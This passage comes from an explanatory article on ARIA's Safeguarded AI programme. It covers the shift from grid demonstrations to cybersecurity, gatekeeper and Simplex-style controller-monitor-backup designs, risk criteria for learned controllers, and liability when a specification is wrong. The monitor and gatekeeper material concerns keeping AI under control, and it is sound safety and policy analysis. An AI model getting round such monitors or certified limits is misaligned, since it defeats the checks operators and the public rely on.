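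ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, citing the pace of AI progress, although the first-phase projects will run to completion. The demonstrations were meant to encourage companies to offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. The original plan assumed that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false and cybersecurity more urgent.

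Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She puts cybersecurity first but keeps energy, transport and industrial processes as later targets. One design she has in mind resembles the Simplex architecture, with a single certificate covering the controller, monitor and backup together. She leaves open whether to launch another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme ends.

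These changes are weak evidence about whether guarantees for a learned grid controller are feasible. ARIA doesn't report that a team tried to certify such a controller and failed. Much of the early applied work was preparation. For instance, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 specialists and built mathematical models. The cancellation does, however, remove what would have been a substantial test of the method on physical systems.

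Within the programme, Dalrymple prefers information technology partly because its feedback loops are much faster, which suggests that a physical demonstration would take longer. Ammann writes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She favours trained certificates, but existing ones cover systems far smaller than a national grid, so whether they would work at that scale is uncertain.

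A proof for a firewall, Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration, also avoids much of the modelling that a grid requires. The specification can define exactly which messages may pass, and the proof doesn't need forecasts of weather or customer demand. Success would show that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but not that a grid model is accurate.

### Who sets the limit and who answers for a mistake

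TR 5469 leaves the choice of risk criterion open, and that choice can determine whether a controller is acceptable. Suppose a hand-written controller breaks the battery's limit once in 1,000 years, and a learned one does so once in 800 years, or once in 2,000 years with a filter. French railways traditionally require a new system to be at least as safe as the old one, so the company couldn't use the learned controller without the filter under that rule. A fixed limit of once in 500 years would allow the learned controller even without the filter. British law would require the filter unless its cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

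The draft third edition of IEC 61508 doesn't set the integrity level for any industry, because that requires detailed knowledge of the industry. Legislators and regulators usually set the level, sometimes as a published number. For instance, the British government accepts an expected three hours a year in which electricity supply falls short of demand. This three-hour standard covers shortages of generating capacity, not the chance that a controller causes a cascading failure.

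A formal specification contains the same kind of choice, even if it looks purely technical. Whoever writes 0.5 Hz into the battery's specification decides how much disturbance customers must put up with. Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in such choices, and her programme funds research on how to combine their preferences. A public hearing could reasonably consider how often a blackout is acceptable, but few participants could judge whether that requires 0.5 Hz or 0.4. Engineers would have to translate the hearing's answer into a limit in hertz and explain how they did it.

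If the specification is wrong, the operator is usually the first to be held responsible. The International Society of Automation's working group notes that infrastructure regulations typically bind owners and operators but not their suppliers. An operator therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the supplier's evidence and specifies who pays for a fault. The EU AI Act partly changes this by placing duties on both suppliers and operators.

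The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, also treat software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but a factory can't use these rules to claim for lost production. The manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be difficult for a network as small as the battery's, because a verifier could have found the fault at 0.37 Hz.

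Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone followed a bad rule. Spain's voltage limits before the blackout lacked margin, so even a controller proven to obey them would have operated without enough margin. The authorities that approve such limits share responsibility for them.

It is harder to show that a probability was wrong than that a specification was wrong, because a rare failure can always be bad luck. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a controller fails once in 10,000 years and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 100 years. If the controller fails in its first year, confidence in the lower failure rate falls to about 8 percent. That is a strong reason to withdraw the controller, but it doesn't show that the assessor was careless. An investigator would need to see how the assessor arrived at the 90 percent, so the operator should keep that reasoning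 along with the test records and the proof.
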